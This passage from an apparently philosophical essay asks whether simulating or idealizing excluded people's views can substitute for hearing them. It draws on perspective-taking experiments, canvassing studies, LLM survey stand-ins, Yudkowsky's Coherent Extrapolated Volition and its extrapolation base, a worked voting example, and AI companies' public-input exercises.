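Kidder is answering critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom, who thinks empathy is too partial to guide moral judgment. People empathise more with their own group, with those nearby and with single individuals rather than large numbers. Kidder accepts the evidence and adds the worry that people empathise most easily with those who already see a moral problem as they do, and then take the shared feeling as a sign that they were right. He thinks the kind of effort he describes can correct this. But one of his remedies is to ask the people concerned, so he concedes a good deal to Young in defending imagination.

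### Several lives in one mind

An idealized insider would have all the knowledge that Oregon's respondents lacked. In the 1990s, the American philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that one mind could have it. They were criticising the theory that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she fully knew what each life open to her would be like. Singer's test of imagining each affected person's life in turn requires the same ability, so their objections bear on it too.

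Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how the idealized person could learn what a life is like. She has to undergo some experiences because a description of them isn't enough. If she lives one life after another and remembers them all, she will get some of them wrong. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community is not having lived any other way, and a visitor with vivid memories of ten other lives would have a different experience. The same would be true of an insider who tried out a childhood in slavery while remembering her own freedom. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end, we have no particular reason to trust her judgment in that condition.

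In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati adds that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. A devout woman may see something in a life of prayer that a sceptic can't, and nobody can be wholeheartedly devout and sceptical at once. An idealizer could give the woman a new character that would let her appreciate more, but it is unclear why her original self should accept the new self's preferences as a guide to her own good.

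The idealizer can answer that no real decision requires anyone to compare every possible life. A legislator voting on abolition has to compare slavery with freedom, and Douglass and Equiano had experienced both. They were free when they wrote about slavery, and no one dismisses their judgment of it for that reason.

A more ambitious answer has the idealizer model each person separately and let the models talk to each other, so that no single mind has to be devout and sceptical at the same time. The calculation then becomes a simulated conversation, which is most of what Habermas asked for. The shorter answer depends on witnesses who came from the excluded group. Neither answer shows that an insider could work out alone what the excluded would say, though both make Sobel and Rosati's problem look less serious than it first does.

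### Decisions that nobody has to live with

Anderson's doubts are more about deliberation than knowledge. In the Examining Ethics interview, she says that when philosophers consult their intuitions about an imaginary case, they picture an act and its consequences, and then their own moral response. She calls this simulated deliberation. Her favourite example is a thought experiment about abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which people grow from seeds that drift in through windows and take root in the carpet. One seed gets through a tiny tear in a householder's screen, and the question is whether she may vacuum it up. Anderson thinks a society whose members reproduced this way would be so unlike ours that we have no idea what rules would make sense there.

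People often regret even real decisions that they made carefully. Anderson expects simulated deliberation to do worse, because we don't take the imagined choice seriously as one we might face.

An idealizer can fairly reply that people who regret a careful decision didn't know how the result would feel, whereas an ideal deliberator would. Anderson is also mainly attacking the search for principles that hold in every possible world, which is much more ambitious than forecasting how freed people in Jamaica would respond to wages.

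The modest forecasts have a poor record too, as Condorcet's timetable showed. The most important difference here between making a choice and only imagining it may be that people usually find out if a real choice was a mistake. Someone who only imagined choosing can believe for the rest of his life that he chose well, as Condorcet apparently did.

### Imagining compared with asking

In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley report 25 experiments on how well people do when they try to see things as someone else does. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better.

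In the experiments, participants tried to read emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot liars, or predict what a stranger or a spouse would like. The researchers told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective and gave a control group no special instructions. Across all 25 experiments, imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The researchers had expected the opposite, and they kept running new tests partly to find a situation in which it helped.

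The final experiment compared imagining with asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner had to predict how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The average numbers of exactly correct predictions were:

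| What the predictor did first | Correct out of 20 | How many they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, the predictors did better after hearing the answers, although they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number on a scale. The last column is more useful because it shows that people who had only imagined the answers were about as confident as people who had asked. An insider who has sincerely tried to imagine living under slavery or purdah can't tell from his own confidence whether he has succeeded.

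The experiments also suggest that correcting a bias helps only if people have something more accurate to use instead. Taking another's perspective tended to reduce egocentrism, the habit of assuming that others know and want what we do. In one puzzle, a girl's sister moves the violin while the girl is out, and people told to take the girl's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the new place. But when people stopped relying on their own views, they replaced them with guesses that were no more accurate. Spouses agree about a lot, so assuming that a husband thinks as you do is a reasonable way to predict his views.

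The experiments mostly tested small judgments, and no participant had power over another. A master would probably do worse than a spouse, because he has reasons not to know what his slaves think. Asking them wouldn't necessarily help either. Eyal and colleagues recommend putting people in a situation where they can answer honestly, but slaves on a plantation could not answer their master honestly.

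### Stories on the doorstep

A person can judge someone else's opinions accurately without changing their own moral attitudes. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have studied how such attitudes change by sending canvassers to voters' homes. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three experiments involving 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

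The first took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections and concerned unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. They asked one group for their opinions, answered common misconceptions and made arguments for more welcoming policies. They did the same with a second group but also exchanged stories without passing judgment. Canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. A third group had a short chat about something else. The researchers then surveyed everyone for several months, in what looked like an unrelated study.

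Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Arguments with stories moved attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and some of the effect was still there three to six months later. This is a small change, enough to take an average voter from the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile. The share of the listed policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. The other two experiments were about transgender people. Averaged over the follow-up surveys, and including people who ended the conversation early, the effects were as follows:

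| Conversation | Subject | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only, in person | Immigrants | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Arguments and personal stories, in person | Immigrants | 0.08 |
| Arguments, personal stories and a video, in person | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Arguments and a stranger's story on video | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Arguments and personal stories, by phone | Transgender people | 0.04 |

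In an earlier study in South Florida, *Durably reducing transphobia*, the same researchers had found that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice for at least three months, with an effect about twice as large as the best of these. At the time they thought it worked because voters recalled being judged themselves and so imagined what transgender people go through. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested that explanation by removing the prompts to draw on a parallel experience or to speak on an outsider's behalf, and the conversations worked just as well. Hearing about the outsider's experience, which they call "perspective-getting", was enough, which is consistent with the results from the couples.

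These results don't show that excluded people have to speak for themselves. It made no significant difference whether the canvasser belonged to the group, and a stranger on video was as effective as a live exchange. Apparently an insider can pass on testimony effectively, as British campaigners did with the accounts of former slaves, but someone in the excluded group first had to supply the story.

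The experiments also measure persuasion, and people can be persuaded of falsehoods too. Kalla and Broockman say their theory is neutral about what the stories contain, so a moving story about a crime by an immigrant might shift attitudes the other way. Larson and Lewis (2024) note that most such studies come from industrialised countries, while most refugees live elsewhere.

### Language models as stand-ins for groups

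Some researchers and companies now have language models answer surveys in place of people. A researcher can tell a model to answer as a blind person or a Black woman and collect a hundred replies in minutes. This practice is the closest we have to a test of whether a well-read outsider can work out what a group would say.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities. They asked the models about politics and about what it is like to be, for example, a non-binary person in American society, and gave them some tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. They put the same questions to members of each group and to outsiders, who answered as if they belonged to it. This let them see whether a model's answers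 were closer to the group's own or to an outsider's impression of the group.

For some groups, the models' answers resembled those of the outsiders. On the question about what life is like, Wang and colleagues tested four models on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of these for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On political questions, the result held in more than half of the comparisons for women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but in fewer than a third for white people. It largely disappeared on tasks with more constrained answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 remarked that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border, although blind people have opinions about immigration that don't depend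 on such images.

Every model also made groups look more uniform than they are, giving less varied answers than the human members did on nearly every measure. In answers about being non-binary, the models kept returning to people ignoring one's pronouns, while one human participant explained that he identified as transmasculine and used two sets of pronouns. Standpoint theorists think people reason partly from differences within their group, so a simulated group without those differences would be a poor place to look for a standpoint.

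Wang and colleagues trace both faults to how developers train the models. Writers seldom state their identity, so a text that mentions a "blind person" may well have a sighted author. That would also explain the result for white people, who rarely call themselves white, though others do. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which pushes out less common ones.

Some fixes helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

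The experiments date from the summer of 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe the models of 2026. Wang and colleagues predicted that the faults would persist as long as developers trained models to predict online text, but they made no claims about other training methods.

A later experiment had better results with a different method. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. When the model answered a standard social survey on each person's behalf, it matched their answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own two weeks later. It did less well when given only a demographic description. This is a considerable success for simulation, but it also shows the value of asking people directly, since each simulation was based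 on a long interview with the real person.

### From a poor simulation to a perfect one

None of these failures shows that an ideal simulation is impossible. A model that imitates sighted people's ideas about blindness has learned from the wrong sources, and a perfect model would by definition not make that mistake. The idealizer can give a similar reply about the couples and the Oregon survey, because bad guesses by people with little information are weak evidence of what a mind with complete information would conclude.

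Records are thinnest for the people who were most completely excluded. Laws against teaching enslaved people to read are one reason so few of them left their own accounts. Wang and colleagues note that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures have always preferred speech to writing. A clever enough reader can infer a lot from account books and court cases, as historians do, but must then rely on what slave owners chose to write down.

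Predictions of what people would think after ideal reflection also can't be checked directly. Eyal's predictors could be scored because their partners filled in the same questionnaire, but no one can give a questionnaire to the person a partner would be with full information and no bias. A developer could test a simulator on what people think now, but its accuracy might not carry over to what they would think after ideal reflection. Eyal's predictors who asked about half of the statements did no better than the control group on the other half, though this was because the researchers had used statements that were unrelated to each other.

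The closest available check is to show people the result. A simulator could tell a woman what she would supposedly conclude after ideal reflection, explain why, and let her answer. Suppose she hears the full explanation and still rejects the conclusion. If voice is only evidence, her refusal is one more fact for the simulator to weigh, and the simulator may still be right that she is mistaken. But if the norm requires her agreement, her refusal means that requirement hasn't been met.

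## Whose reflection an extrapolation procedure should include

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets stricter limits on people than on machines when they predict what someone else would want. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should drop the matter, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought that people predict each other badly and are too fond of running each other's lives. He expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to predict much better, and he wanted to let it go much further in acting on its predictions.

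He also thought such an AI should not argue with people who dislike its conclusions, or even show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. So a woman who rejected its view of what she would want might never learn how it reached that view or be able to point out a mistake. Her influence would depend on earlier choices about whose wishes the AI starts from and whether it lets those people affect one another.

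### What the procedure idealizes

Yudkowsky separates what people decide from what he calls their volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want after four changes:

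- They know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They think faster and better, and so find solutions they would otherwise have missed.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the AI ignores the plan.
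- They have "grown up farther together". The AI predicts how people would change by living among one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

Growing up together is the change that comes closest to letting people hear one another. An AI that included it would predict what each British merchant of 1780 would think after years of contact with everyone else in the extrapolation base, rather than idealizing him separately. If enslaved people were in the base, some of that contact would be with them.

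Contact doesn't guarantee being listened to, though. Masters and slaves had contact every day. Yudkowsky doesn't say on what terms the imagined people would meet, such as whether the merchant could leave when the conversation turned unpleasant. These terms could matter a great deal, as the voting rule did for women in small discussion groups.

He also expects the AI to leave out some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trashy television. It might leave out strikes and boycotts too, since few people hope that their wiser selves will change their minds under pressure. If Anderson is right about abolition, the AI would then leave out what made the powerful listen.

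A designer could easily overlook the part of the proposal about people growing up together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which gives Yudkowsky's later account, describes three ways to idealize an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control. None of these requires growing up together, and the short definition of the whole proposal doesn't mention it either. A merchant who considered every existing argument would come across those of the enslaved, but some arguments depend on ideas that people form only by meeting, such as the concept of sexual harassment.

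Yudkowsky had slavery in mind when he designed the procedure. He wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that seem harmless now but that we would come to see as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He measures how far the AI has gone by how hard its conclusion would be to explain. At a short distance, people would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious, and at a long distance they could not understand it. For a committed slaveholder, abolition was at least a medium distance away. To reach it, the AI would have to go further than Yudkowsky wants human helpers to go.

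### How much agreement it needs

In coherent extrapolated volition, "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's idealized wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, but leave pizza toppings alone, because people would still disagree about them. If the AI found no agreement on anything, the designers would have to conclude that they had probably defined people's wishes badly.

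Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as on how many people share them. Yudkowsky says a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. He first proposed that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He then came to doubt whether such rules should be built in from the start, since they might make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one.

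Giving extra weight to strong feelings should help a small group that suffers badly under a practice. It is less clear that the group would also benefit from a rule that requires more agreement to change something than to prevent something. Abolition prevents further enslavement, but it also overturns an existing institution, so a slaveholder would say it needs the higher level of agreement.

Yudkowsky hopes that agreement will emerge because hatreds cancel out and goodwill adds up. The hatred that Israelis and Palestinians may feel for each other would cancel out, while the goodwill that Gandhi and Martin Luther King felt toward everyone would add up. This is plausible when two hostile groups are of similar size. But when 90 percent of a population despises the other 10 percent, the minority is too small to cancel out much of the contempt.

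Idealizing people further may also make them agree less. *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, includes the objection that extrapolation and coherence are in tension because people's ideas about who they wish they were vary enormously. One suggestion there is to find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only that. In 1780, that would have meant starting from a consensus that did not include abolishing slavery, which few people with any power had thought of.

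Rules that protect a passionate minority can also reward a cruel one. Arbital borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which representatives of different views bargain and can spend their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. In the original model, if the talks fail, a randomly chosen representative becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out how dangerous this is. Suppose that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100 and an empty future is worth 0, then failed talks are worth, to everybody else,

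0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 percent would give up almost the entire future in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023. A designer therefore can't protect excluded groups simply by giving more weight to whoever cares most, but also has to distinguish people who want to escape harm from people who want to cause it.

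### Why the base is everyone alive

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers have no right to a bigger say than anyone else. He imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting its values wrong. He would want them to extrapolate everyone, rather than give it their own values or extrapolate only the men they consider wise. They would give him the same advice, because they couldn't expect him to extrapolate only Muslims. He therefore thinks he should extrapolate everyone too, as he would advise them to do.

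Arbital also makes an argument based on power. Giving everyone alive an equal say is what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. Agreeing on it early might keep rival groups from fighting over who controls the AI. Those who can't fight or withdraw their support have no claim under this argument. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard is dead and can't object to being left out, and other mammals are not funding the project.

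By this argument, Parliament in 1780 should have included whoever could cause it trouble. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue would have earned a place by their revolution, while those on an island with less unrest might have had none. Some groups did win rights in a similar way, but this explains poorly why they deserved them. Arbital doesn't apply the argument consistently either. It includes infants and tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because their relatives might take offence and they will live in the future the AI shapes, but also because ignoring them would be unkind.

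A critic commenting on Arbital's page doubts that equal weight is the obvious choice even among the powerful. A rich woman might want to weight people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might want to include the dead. If the aim is to prevent conflict, each participant needs enough influence to have no reason to leave the agreement. But equal weight would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to wreck the agreement. I think the critic is right that the argument from power favours the powerful, so equality needs a moral defence, just as Kitcher's ideal conversation does.

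Equality also carries a risk that Yudkowsky admits. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after idealization, they might vote to take away the say of the other 20 percent, or let anyone create artificial minds and torture them. In 2004 he refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The later account proposes a check:

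1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
2. It separately works out what the people who contributed to the project would want, weighted by their contributions, and lets them approve or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again without those parts of people's idealized wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power.
4. The contributors approve or reject the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down.

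The check might stop a horrific result, but it gives a veto to insiders, who would still judge by their own values. A result that took most of their wealth to compensate people they had harmed might look horrific to them. Idealization is meant to correct that bias, but it was meant to do so in the first step too, and the check is there in case that step goes wrong.

### Why not choose the best people?

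If insiders are going to have a veto anyway, a designer might prefer to pick good ones and extrapolate only them. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners, because scanning billions of brains may be impractical and many people would refuse. It also argues that scientists are likely to be more civilised than average, and that a fairly uniform group would produce clearer agreement. Leaving out everyone else would be unfair, but the essay treats this as trivial next to all the joy and suffering at stake.

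One commenter replied that Nobel winners stand out mostly for their intelligence, not their moral character, and that extrapolation would give everyone that intelligence. Yudkowsky had already argued, similarly, that if our best people aren't good enough, we will have to idealize them, and if we can do that, we can idealize everyone. He also thinks that programmers who choose their own standard of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy.

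The essay fairly answers that idealization may not work perfectly, so a designer who doubts it should start with people whose values need less improvement. But the same doubt is a reason to include people who would notice what the chosen group had missed. The scientist and the person whose life he misunderstands might well reach the same view if idealization were perfect, but if it were only fairly good, the scientist might keep his mistake, and the other members of a uniform group would probably share it.

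As a leading mathematician and the secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, Condorcet would have been an excellent candidate for such a group. A panel of men like him might have agreed that slavery was a crime and still adopted his timetable for ending it.

### Should animals and digital minds be in the base?

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues for a much larger base. He wants the AI to do what all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds that can feel, would agree they want after long thought in ideal conditions. He thinks designers can't leave this choice to the AI, because they have to decide whose interests count, how to identify those interests and how to combine them before the AI can start.

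Most of Moret's opponents agree that animals matter. They say that if humans ought to care about animals, idealized humans will, so the AI will protect animals even if the procedure excludes them. Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Idealized men might care about women as much as about themselves, but few people would want to rely on this if they could include women directly, because women would be harmed if the prediction was wrong. He thinks the risk is worse for animals, since humans already inflict great suffering on them for slightly better meals.

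Arbital gives three replies:

- We could be wrong about animals. If humans would decide on reflection to include them, the AI can add them later, but including them at the start might lock in a mistake.
- Caring about an animal's welfare doesn't commit us to carrying out its idealized wishes, which might be very strange. Idealized animals might want to rule over other suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals, so it is fair to ask those who care about them to spend some of their influence on protecting them. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small minority with strong feelings should prevail.

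The last reply is the best of the three. It explains how animals could be safe without a vote, as infants mostly are, but only where people have little to gain from harming them. Moret worries more about digital minds, which an AI or its users might find useful to create in enormous numbers, perhaps in simulations of history that repeat past suffering.

The replies also need to be consistent with each other. Moret notes that if including animals might change what the AI does, then excluding them may leave them worse off. So a defender of the human-only version can't claim both that excluding animals is necessary and that they will do just as well if excluded. She has to argue that including them would make the outcome worse.

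Moret argues that it would not, because he expects prey animals' wish to avoid suffering to outweigh predators' wish to eat them. He also considers how to include beings who don't exist yet. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could mass-produce minds that were easy to please and ignore everyone else. Under his rule, the AI acts at each moment on the wishes of those who exist then, and includes new beings' wishes once they exist.

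He does not say that anyone should build this. Trying to include all sentient beings could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged what made them suffer might also create a great many miserable ones. He concludes that we have strong reasons to include all sentient beings, which other reasons may outweigh.

Giving weight to an animal's interests would also be much easier than including the animal in a discussion. To let a squirrel take part, the AI would have to give it language and the ability to reflect, and the changed squirrel might no longer speak for squirrels. The problem is much smaller for excluded humans, who can already speak.

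Anyone who starts outside the base has to wait for those inside to vote them in. Yudkowsky mentions that idealized humans could extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Insiders can vote to include outsiders, as men in Parliament and American legislatures did when they gave women the vote. But those men acted after decades of pressure from women, and chimpanzees outside the base could not pressure the idealized humans inside it.

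### Counted or heard: a worked example

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 90 are insiders and ten belong to an excluded group that has to do forced labour. An AI will end the practice if at least 80 percent of the people in its base oppose it after idealization. The AI idealizes each person separately, and 18 insiders (20 percent) come to oppose forced labour. All ten excluded people oppose it.

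If the base contains only insiders, 18 out of 90 people, or 20 percent, oppose the forced labour. Adding the 10 excluded people, who all oppose it, raises opposition to 28 out of 100. That is still a minority, so the forced labour continues even though the excluded have been counted.

Now suppose that the insiders hear from the excluded while they reflect, and that this leads 80 percent of insiders, or 72 people, to oppose the practice. Opposition is then 82 out of 100, so the AI ends the practice. It would have done so even if it had counted only the insiders, because 72 out of 90 is exactly 80 percent.

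| | Excluded not counted | Excluded counted |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders don't hear them** | 20% opposed | 28% opposed |
| **Insiders hear them** | 80% opposed | 82% opposed |

Counting excluded people's views in the total adds at most 8 points, while having others hear those views as they reflect adds at least 54. So whether a small group is counted may matter much less than whether other people hear from it when they reflect.

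The size of the excluded group makes a large difference. If the excluded are a fraction *e* of the population and all oppose the practice, and a fraction *x* of insiders also oppose it, total opposition is *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. For this to reach 80 percent, *x* must be at least (0.8 − *e*) / (1 − *e*). When the excluded are a tenth of the population, counting them lowers the share of insiders who must agree only from 80 to about 78 percent. When they are half, as women are, the share falls to 60 percent. In Saint-Domingue, where roughly nine people in ten were enslaved, counting them would have been enough to reach 80 percent even if no planter had agreed.

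Giving weight to strong feelings helps less than one might expect. Suppose each excluded person's opposition counts *w* times as much as an insider's view. Without a hearing, the weighted share opposed is (18 + 10*w*) / (90 + 10*w*), which doesn't reach 80 percent until *w* is 27. If opponents only had to outweigh supporters, a weight of about 5.5 would be enough. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the designers set the threshold and compare the strength of different people's wishes, and the excluded may have no say in either.

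I chose the numbers to separate the two effects, and they aren't estimates of how large either would be in practice. The jump from 20 to 80 percent is far bigger than anything Kalla and Broockman found when voters listened to personal stories, although idealized people would presumably listen better and for longer. Singer would expect far more than 20 percent of idealized insiders to oppose forced labour before they heard from anyone.

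The example also assumes that every excluded person objects. If some had accepted their position, as people do under what Kitcher calls false consciousness, counting them would help even less at first, and they might need to hear one another before they complained. The example also treats being counted and being heard as independent, but a real community that removed people from the total would probably soon stop listening to them.

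### Reflection by a small group

In the example, 90 insiders reach the right answer by themselves after hearing from the excluded. A small group that listens well could therefore do better than an AI that counts everyone but idealizes each person separately. This is some comfort to people who expect a company or a government to make the first decisions about a superintelligence. It also applies to what some philosophers call a long reflection, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices until it has thought much harder about ethics, perhaps with experts doing most of the work.

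The smallest group in this literature is a single "Last Judge," whom Yudkowsky considers appointing to look at what the AI plans to do and answer only yes or no. He thinks that if people in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky recognizes that a judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected that future. But someone who refuses to look at the plan risks approving a disaster.

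A group doesn't avoid this problem by reflecting longer. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that a person should act on the values an idealized version of her would have. There are many ways to idealize someone, and they may lead to different values depending, for example, on which arguments she hears first or how much of her personality she may rewrite. Her present values may not settle which version has authority over her, and Carlsmith thinks she may at some point simply have to choose.

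For a laboratory, this means that the people who choose how to idealize everyone partly choose the answer. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that different starting definitions might lead to different but equally stable results. This worries him less than it might, as long as all the results are good.

The size of the group matters mainly if people who reflect well can still reach different moral views, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think is likely. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they conclude that we shouldn't expect most people to come to hold the right moral views and also be motivated to act on them. People may agree today partly because they need many of the same things, such as food and safety, whatever else they value. That agreement could disappear once everyone is rich enough to pursue very different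 ideals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a world in which some people find the right views and then trade with the rest. People who care about animals might give up something they want less in return for a ban on cruelty. But trade works best for people who have something to offer. Enslaved people in 1780 had a strong interest in how Parliament voted, but the law treated even their bodies as someone else's property. If reflecting people don't converge, it matters a great deal who belongs to the group, and the people who could correct the most mistakes may have little to offer in trade.

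### What a historical archive leaves out

Another way to avoid relying on one group's present values is to train an AI on how values have changed. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, provides data and tests for this purpose. They trained language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries, so that each model would reflect the values of its period. Other AI systems then try to keep up with the changing values, predict the next change, or cope with the way people and AI influence each other's values over time.

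The aim is sensible, since an AI that copied the values of 1780 exactly would have defended slavery. But for most of those nine centuries only a minority of people could write, and most of those who could were men. Enslaved people left few accounts of their own, and the only record of an escape might be the owner's newspaper advertisement offering a reward. Yudkowsky noticed a similar gap when he wondered how many people are really kind. He remarked that interviews with ordinary people seldom get into the history books.

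A model trained on such texts could learn that educated Britons changed their minds about slavery between 1750 and 1833, but it would have less evidence of what enslaved people said and did to change them. It might then predict the next change from debates among people who publish, and so be slow to detect complaints from anyone else. Books by Equiano and Cugoano would help, but they are a tiny part of the record, and developers would have to choose to give them more weight.

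### Doubts about a single answer, and asking the public

All these versions assume that people's idealized wishes have enough in common to guide an AI. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues reject this assumption in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They trace it to what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that rational people in ideal conditions would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They doubt the axiom and think AI developers don't need it. They would rather treat lasting disagreement as normal and help people live with it. Different communities could adapt AI systems to their own norms and keep revising them, with authority spread over many centres.

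Letting communities live by local norms fits many disagreements better than coherent extrapolated volition does. Two religious communities can use different AI tutors without either having to convert the other. This approach helps less when a community mistreats some of its own members. Southern slaveholders also wanted to live by local norms, and they had already excluded the people they enslaved from setting those norms. Leibo and colleagues can answer that several overlapping authorities give people more places to take a complaint, but someone still has to decide whose complaints those authorities must hear.

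Several AI companies have asked members of the public what they currently want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot, choosing them to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform where they could vote on one another's statements but not reply to them. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on principles that won broad support.

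The organisers looked for statements that people with different opinions could all accept. This excluded a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Requiring agreement across groups keeps a majority from imposing its views, but it will often exclude a minority's complaints too, because they fail unless the majority is already sympathetic. Participants also had no way to reply to the people who voted against them.

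In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible replies to prompts on which people's values differ. It compared their judgments with the written rules for its models and changed some of the rules. In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots in small groups online. The participants answered the same questions before and after the discussions.

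Meta's participants could hear one another, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's mostly supplied votes or ratings. Each company kept the power to decide what to do with the answers. Children and people without internet access took no part. A sample that matches the population will also include only a handful of people from any small group. If ten people in a thousand have a complaint nobody else has thought about, a vote will record it as the opinion of 1 percent.
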